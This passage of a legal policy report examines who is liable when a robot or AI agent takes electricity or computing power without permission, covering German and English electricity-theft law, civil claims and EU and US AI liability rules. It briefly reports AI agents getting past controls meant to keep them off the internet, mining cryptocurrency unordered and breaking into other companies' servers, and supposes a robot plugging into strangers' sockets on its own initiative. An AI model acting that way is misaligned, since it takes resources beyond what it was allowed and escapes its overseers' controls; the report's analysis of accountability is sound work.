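Checking the charger itself would be more precise. In Plug and Charge, the car verifies the charger's certificate before it sends its own. A robot that accepted power only after a similar check could not charge from an ordinary socket, because a socket has no certificate. The check would also have to confirm that the robot was entitled to use the charger, since a genuine certificate proves only the charger's identity.

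Such a strict rule would sometimes leave a robot stranded with a flat battery, and somebody would have to fetch it. Deployers would be tempted to add an emergency exception or approve more chargers, particularly where the nearest approved one was far away. An exception for low batteries would apply when the robot has the most reason to take power.

The limit's strength also depends on which part of the machine enforces it. If the AI model can edit the list of approved chargers, it can bypass the limit, and OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. A separate circuit in the battery could refuse current from an unapproved charger whatever the model did. A deployer who wanted free electricity could still reprogram the circuit, but a cover on the shop's socket would keep that robot out.

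## Who answers in law when a machine takes power?

A court can't fine a robot or order it to pay damages. If a delivery robot charges from a shop's socket without permission, any legal responsibility falls on a person or company. That could be the robot's deployer, its developer, or a separate owner, such as a leasing firm, but sometimes nobody is responsible. The outcome also depends on whether the shopkeeper calls the police or seeks compensation.

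### Why electricity needed its own offence

In two rulings in the late 1890s, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, decided that electricity was not a thing. German law defined theft as taking a thing, so somebody who tapped a power line had not committed theft. Burning another person's gas was theft, because gas is matter, but lawyers could not agree whether electricity was matter or a force like falling water.

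The German parliament first debated a bill to close the gap on 27 February 1900 and passed it on 23 March, according to Reichstagsprotokolle's *Elektrizität*, an index to the parliament's records. The law of 9 April, *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900), made it a crime to draw someone else's electrical energy from an installation through a conductor not intended for the regular taking of energy from it. The offender had to intend to appropriate the energy unlawfully. Attempting the offence was also a crime.

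Germany's offence of taking electricity is now section 248c of its criminal code, and there were 882 cases in 2007, according to Brodowski (2010), *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?* Some German scholars think the special offence is unnecessary, because electrons are matter and a thief could be said to take them. Brodowski disagrees, because the electrons mostly shift about in the wire and their movements cancel out, while the thief gains the use of the energy.

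England also kept a separate offence for electricity when it rewrote its theft law. Section 13 of the Theft Act 1968, headed *Abstracting of electricity*, applies to anyone who "dishonestly uses without due authority" any electricity, or dishonestly causes it to be wasted or diverted. The maximum sentence is five years. In *Low v Blease* (1975), a court held that someone who made telephone calls without paying had not stolen the electricity they used, because electricity was not property under the Act.

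Until Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, prosecutors used section 13 to charge computer hackers with abstracting electricity, because no other offence fitted. The electricity was only a small part of what the hackers had done wrong.

Under the German electricity offence, according to Brodowski, an employee who plays a demanding game on a work computer commits no crime, because the extra power comes through a cable that the employer installed for the computer. By the same reasoning, a person who ordered an agent to mine cryptocurrency on an employer's processors would not commit the German offence but might commit the English one. ROME apparently did this kind of mining without an order. Modern computer crime laws fit the agents that broke into other companies' servers better than they fit ROME, which already had access to the processors.

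### Is an open socket an invitation?

The delivery robot puts an ordinary plug into an ordinary socket. German lawyers disagree about whether that can be a crime, because a socket is a conductor intended for taking electricity. A common view is that it is an offence if the owner has forbidden the use, either in general or in the particular case. Another view is that anyone who puts a suitable plug into a socket is using it normally and commits no offence.

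Brodowski's own test is whether the owner intended the socket for connecting electrical devices in general. If so, someone who plugs in without permission may break a contract or owe money, but has not committed this crime. A shop's outside socket that staff use for lights and a pressure washer would probably pass that test, so the robot's use of it to recharge would not be criminal, even with a "private" sign above it. On the common view, the sign could make it criminal.

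Owners can also consent without being asked. Brodowski mentions train sockets marked with a picture of a laptop. Passengers have no contractual right to the electricity, but the railway plainly consents to their use of it. He suggests that an airport operator would be amused if a passenger asked permission to charge a phone before boarding. A shopkeeper might feel the same way about a phone, but consent is harder to presume when a company's robot stands against the wall for an hour, charging its battery for the company's benefit.

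Under English law, dishonestly plugging a device into a socket without permission can be an offence, whatever conductor the person uses and however little electricity the device takes. In 2015 police in London arrested a man for charging his phone on a train, which used electricity worth £0.00052. The robot's 18 cents' worth is more than 200 times that amount.

Prosecutors did not charge the man, and three years later the railway introduced charging sockets for passengers. The value of the electricity affects whether anybody prosecutes, but not whether there is an offence. In Germany, prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim when the value is low, unless they see a public interest in prosecuting. They can also drop a minor case without asking the court.

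### Whose dishonesty?

English courts judge dishonesty by first establishing what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then applying the standards of ordinary decent people. A robot cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors need a person whose beliefs they can prove. That person is different for each of the four causes described at the start of this report.

Responsibility is simplest to assign when someone orders the machine to take power. A deployer who tells a robot to charge from strangers' sockets is using the electricity, with the robot as a tool. English law already treats an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief, and the case of a robot is simpler.

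An offender is harder to identify when the developer built the robot to use any socket. The developer has not used the shop's electricity, and the deployer may not know that the robot does this by default. A developer who advertised the robot as a way to get free power might be guilty of encouraging an offence, but careless design alone would not normally be dishonest.

A deployer may also wrongly believe that the robot is allowed to use a socket, for instance because a landlord said the contract covered every socket in the yard when one belonged to the shop. Under German law, that deployer would lack the necessary intent. Brodowski says the same of a person who wrongly thinks that the owner has agreed or has provided the socket for general use.

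If the robot took power to finish its deliveries and nobody ordered or expected it to, there is probably no crime. That can change once somebody finds out. Suppose an engineer traces 30 unexplained charges to the same shop and tells the operations manager, who keeps sending the robot down the same street with the same software. Criminal law seldom punishes people for merely failing to stop something, but the manager is doing more than that by sending the robot out every morning knowing what it will do.

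The manager could still say that the company meant to pay. According to CPAG's *Theft of fuel*, guidance from a British anti-poverty charity, a person commits the English offence by using electricity without the supplier's authority and with no intention of paying for it, even if nobody damages or interferes with a meter. It would be hard to convict a company that found the shopkeeper and paid for all 30 charges, about $5.40, but much easier to convict one that deleted the charging log.

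This gives deployers a reason not to check their logs. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving it is harder than proving that a manager received a message. Convicting the company itself can also be difficult, since prosecutors may have to show that someone senior enough was involved, and an engineer may not qualify.

Police first have to establish who was in control. In October 2026 police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot and two teenagers' phones while investigating possible sexual harassment. They said the teenagers had controlled the robot, but investigators still had to find out whether somebody had programmed its movements in advance or was directing them at the time (ABC News, *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl*, 2026). Either way, a person would have determined what the robot did. If a robot was found drawing power from a shop's socket,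 investigators would also have to consider whether its model had chosen to plug in, and most of the evidence would be on computers belonging to the deployer or the developer.

### Should the deployer have to explain?

Power companies have long had a similar problem of proof. An inspector finds a bypassed meter, but nobody saw who bypassed it. Under India's Electricity Act 2003, once a prosecutor proves that an unauthorised means of taking electricity existed, the court presumes that the customer dishonestly caused the electricity to be used, unless the customer proves otherwise.

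Florida's rule is narrower. Altered equipment on a person's property counts as initial evidence of guilt only if a deliberate attempt to avoid payment is the sole explanation for it, the person benefited from the lower cost, and somebody received the service for at least one full billing period.

These laws reasonably assume that the customer controls the building, saves money and is usually the person best placed to explain what happened. The assumption can be wrong when the person using the electricity is not responsible for the building, as the Malaysian landlord found when the power company claimed money for Bitcoin mining in a rented house.

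The existing presumptions would not help the shopkeeper, because nobody has tampered with the meter and the customer named on the account is the victim. A presumption for robots would have to be that the deployer authorised any charge its robot took. This has some merit, because the deployer controls the robot, gets the energy and holds the logs, while the shopkeeper may have only a photograph.

But the benefit is much weaker evidence when a robot takes the power. A household that stopped paying for electricity would almost certainly notice the saving, but a delivery company might easily miss 18 cents. The robot might not even have plugged itself in, since a passer-by could have found it stranded and done so to help. The presumption would also treat a robot that acted on its own as if the deployer had ordered it to, which the prosecutor should have to prove.

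The presumption is therefore too strong for a criminal conviction over a single recharge. It makes more sense for a bill, where the deployer would pay for the electricity unless it could show that it had permission. Florida's billing-period condition suggests when suspicion might reasonably increase, because a deployer that kept logs has had a fair chance to notice a month of repeated recharging at the same shop.

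### Who pays the shopkeeper?

Suppose the robot uses 18 cents' worth of electricity while charging and burns out the shop's old socket, which costs $150 to replace. The deployer leases the robot from another company, and nobody ordered the robot to use the socket. The shopkeeper could try several civil claims.

| Claim | Main difficulty | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | proving that somebody was careless | the deployer or developer, for the socket |
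| Interference with property | showing that a person intended it | nobody, unless a person gave the order |
| Unjust enrichment | it covers only what the deployer gained | the deployer, for the electricity |
| Vicarious liability | a robot is not an employee | nobody for the robot's act, but the deployer for an employee's |
| Product liability | a shop's property may not qualify | nobody here, but perhaps the developer at a private home |
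| Strict liability, as for straying cattle | the law does not yet apply it to robots | the deployer, at least for the socket |

**Negligence** is the most general claim. In California, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves, except so far as the victims brought the injury on themselves, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). American courts sometimes judge care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. It is careless to leave out a precaution if

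C < P × L

where C is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a list of permitted chargers costs $5 per robot per year, and each robot without one makes ten unauthorised charges a year. If one charge in 500 burns out a $150 socket, the expected loss is 10 × $150 / 500 = $3, so leaving out the list is not careless. Adding the invented fire risk used earlier for the lock, 50 cents per charge, raises the expected loss to $8, and the deployer should have used the list. A court would rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows that a negligence case may depend on a small risk of fire rather than on the electricity.

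The developer might have to pay part of the damages if it knew about the default setting and did not warn the deployer. The leasing company would probably pay nothing unless it had been careless, for example by supplying a robot with a battery it knew to be faulty. If the shopkeeper knew that the socket was unsafe and a court put 30% of the blame on the shop, the $150 would fall to $105. The shop might not recover the 18 cents, because negligence law in many places does not cover purely financial losses.

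A claim for interference with property does not require proof of carelessness, but somebody must have meant to interfere, so it suits cases where a robot acted on orders. Some courts also require harm. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. By that standard, a company whose servers were slowed by an intruding agent would have a better claim than a company whose idle processors were used by one at night.

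Unjust enrichment is the claim that best fits the electricity itself. The shopkeeper would have to show that the deployer gained something at the shop's expense without a legal reason, but not that anybody was at fault. Brodowski notes that using electricity without a contract can lead to such a claim even when it isn't a crime. The deployer would owe about 18 cents. The charge may have saved the robot a long trip to its own charger, and that saving would be worth much more than the electricity, but courts usually start from the market value of what the defendant received.

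Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay damages for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a depot worker told the robot to use shop sockets, the deployer would be liable for the worker's act. Without such a worker, the rule does not apply, because a robot cannot commit a legal wrong.

A deployer does not avoid liability by saying that the robot acted alone. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars. If courts accepted such an argument, a shopkeeper whose electricity a robot had taken would have a claim only against a machine with no money.

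### Robots as straying cattle

Under an older rule, the shopkeeper would not have to prove carelessness. English common law made a person whose cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land pay for the damage, even if the fences were good and the gate was shut. This is strict liability, legal responsibility for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. Since at least 2009, robotics researchers have suggested animal law as a model for robots. A cow eating a neighbour's corn is roughly the closest case in the old law to a robot taking electricity from a shop's socket.

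Several details of England's current version, in the Animals Act 1971, would suit robots. The person in possession of the animals pays, so at the shop the deployer would pay, not the leasing company. Victims do not lose their claim merely because they could have put up a fence, and the same could apply to a shopkeeper who had not locked the socket. A landowner may also keep straying livestock and, after 14 days and proper notice to the police, sell it. A shopkeeper with the same right could keep the robot until the deployer paid for the socket.

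The keeper is not liable under this rule for livestock that strayed from a highway it was lawfully using. This exception protects farmers who move animals by road, but it would nearly defeat the purpose of copying the rule for machines, because delivery robots spend most of their working time lawfully on pavements. If a parliament kept the exception unchanged, the keeper of the robot at the shop would not be liable under the rule.

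Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that comparing robots with animals is misleading, including on questions of legal liability. One important difference is that a developer chose how the robot trains and what it may plug into, whereas nobody designed a cow's appetite. The developer can also change both for a whole fleet with one update, but would have too little reason to do it if only the keeper were liable.

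For small losses, the cattle rule still seems a sensible starting point. The shopkeeper would not have to investigate a robot's software over a $150 socket, and the deployer could try to recover the money from the developer. Deployers whose robots stay on permitted chargers would pay almost nothing.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, proposes a much stronger rule. Its July 2026 model bill would make developers strictly liable when their most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm, as for other ultra-hazardous activities. Charging a delivery robot is plainly not ultra-hazardous, but two of the group's arguments also apply when a robot takes electricity it is not entitled to. Victims cannot see the design and training choices they would need to examine to prove negligence, and developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies. Such a contract can settle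 whether the developer or the deployer bears the cost, but it does not bind a shopkeeper who never signed it.

### Moving the deterrent to the deployer

Liability can change a robot's behaviour indirectly, by making that behaviour expensive for the company that deploys it. The company can change the robot's route, charger list or software. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report on AI agents from ARI, calls liability a "stick" that deters harm and compensates victims.

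Liability encourages a deployer to prevent damage only if the deployer expects to pay for it. A fleet of 1,000 robots with the same risks as in the negligence example would make 10,000 unauthorised charges a year, with expected damage of $8,000 from burnt sockets and fires. A charger list for the fleet costs $5,000, so a deployer that had to pay for all the damage would buy the list. If half of the damage never led to a claim, because the robot had driven off before anybody noticed, the deployer would expect to pay only $4,000 and would save money by not buying the list.

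The electricity is worth only $1,800 a year across the fleet, and hardly any of the owners would sue over 18 cents. A fixed penalty could work better than damages. At $30 per proven charge, the deployer would expect to pay $15,000 a year even if owners reported only one charge in 20. Either approach requires someone to be able to trace the robot to its deployer.

ARI also describes a "carrot", which offers companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This might persuade deployers to disclose charging logs that they would otherwise have reason to withhold. The California committee is more critical of immunity in general, because it makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear the cost. Immunity from penalties, but not from paying to repair the socket, would avoid the second problem.

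### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), took effect on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so robots already on the market will stay under the previous rules. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out products first sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, and the EU published it in May 2026, though the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still has the old date.

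Some countries will be late in passing their new product liability laws. On 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Once national law is in place, manufacturers will be liable for defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not at fault. While they still control the software, they can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update. A developer could therefore be liable if an update made a robot's charging unsafe months after the sale.

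The new rules would do little for the shop because they compensate individuals, not companies, and exclude property used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, so the 18 cents would probably not be covered either.

A private householder would be in a better position. The new rules no longer exclude the first €500 of property damage, so a householder could claim for a burnt-out socket. The householder would still have to show that the robot was defective, which under the Directive means unsafe. Taking electricity without permission is not such a defect if the robot does it safely.

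A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with proof. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems classed as high-risk, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 and has since done so. A delivery robot might not have counted as high-risk, but the presumption could still have helped a shopkeeper who had no access to the logs.

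The debate over AI liability returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents reached outside organisations' systems during tests. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, has called for a new approach to liability, while Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the EU's existing AI Act is enough. The new product rules do not settle this dispute, because they would not compensate a company such as Hugging Face for the use of its servers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, a Green member who favours bringing liability rules back said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", while Parliament's centrist parties disagree with one another about whether to do so.

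Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced on 13 October 2025 that the governor had signed the bill, AB 316. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in June 2025, it knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

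The shopkeeper still has to prove the rest of the case. The bill's final text expressly allows evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the blame, although business groups had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody had ever documented a robot taking power on its own initiative. That argument would be fairly good in the first such case but poor after that, and published cases of software agents taking computing capacity have already weakened it.

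The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, but the draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering a robot that takes power without being told to. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. States could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

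The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. It is about frontier AI, the most capable models, so it might cover a humanoid robot controlled by one of these but probably not a delivery robot with a small navigation model.

Another Democratic draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Neither draft puts the main burden on the deployer, who chooses the robot's route, keeps its logs and benefits from the electricity it takes. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would make deployers liable for misusing an AI system or changing it without authorisation. But a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and able to pay, according to National Law Review's *New Federal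 Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
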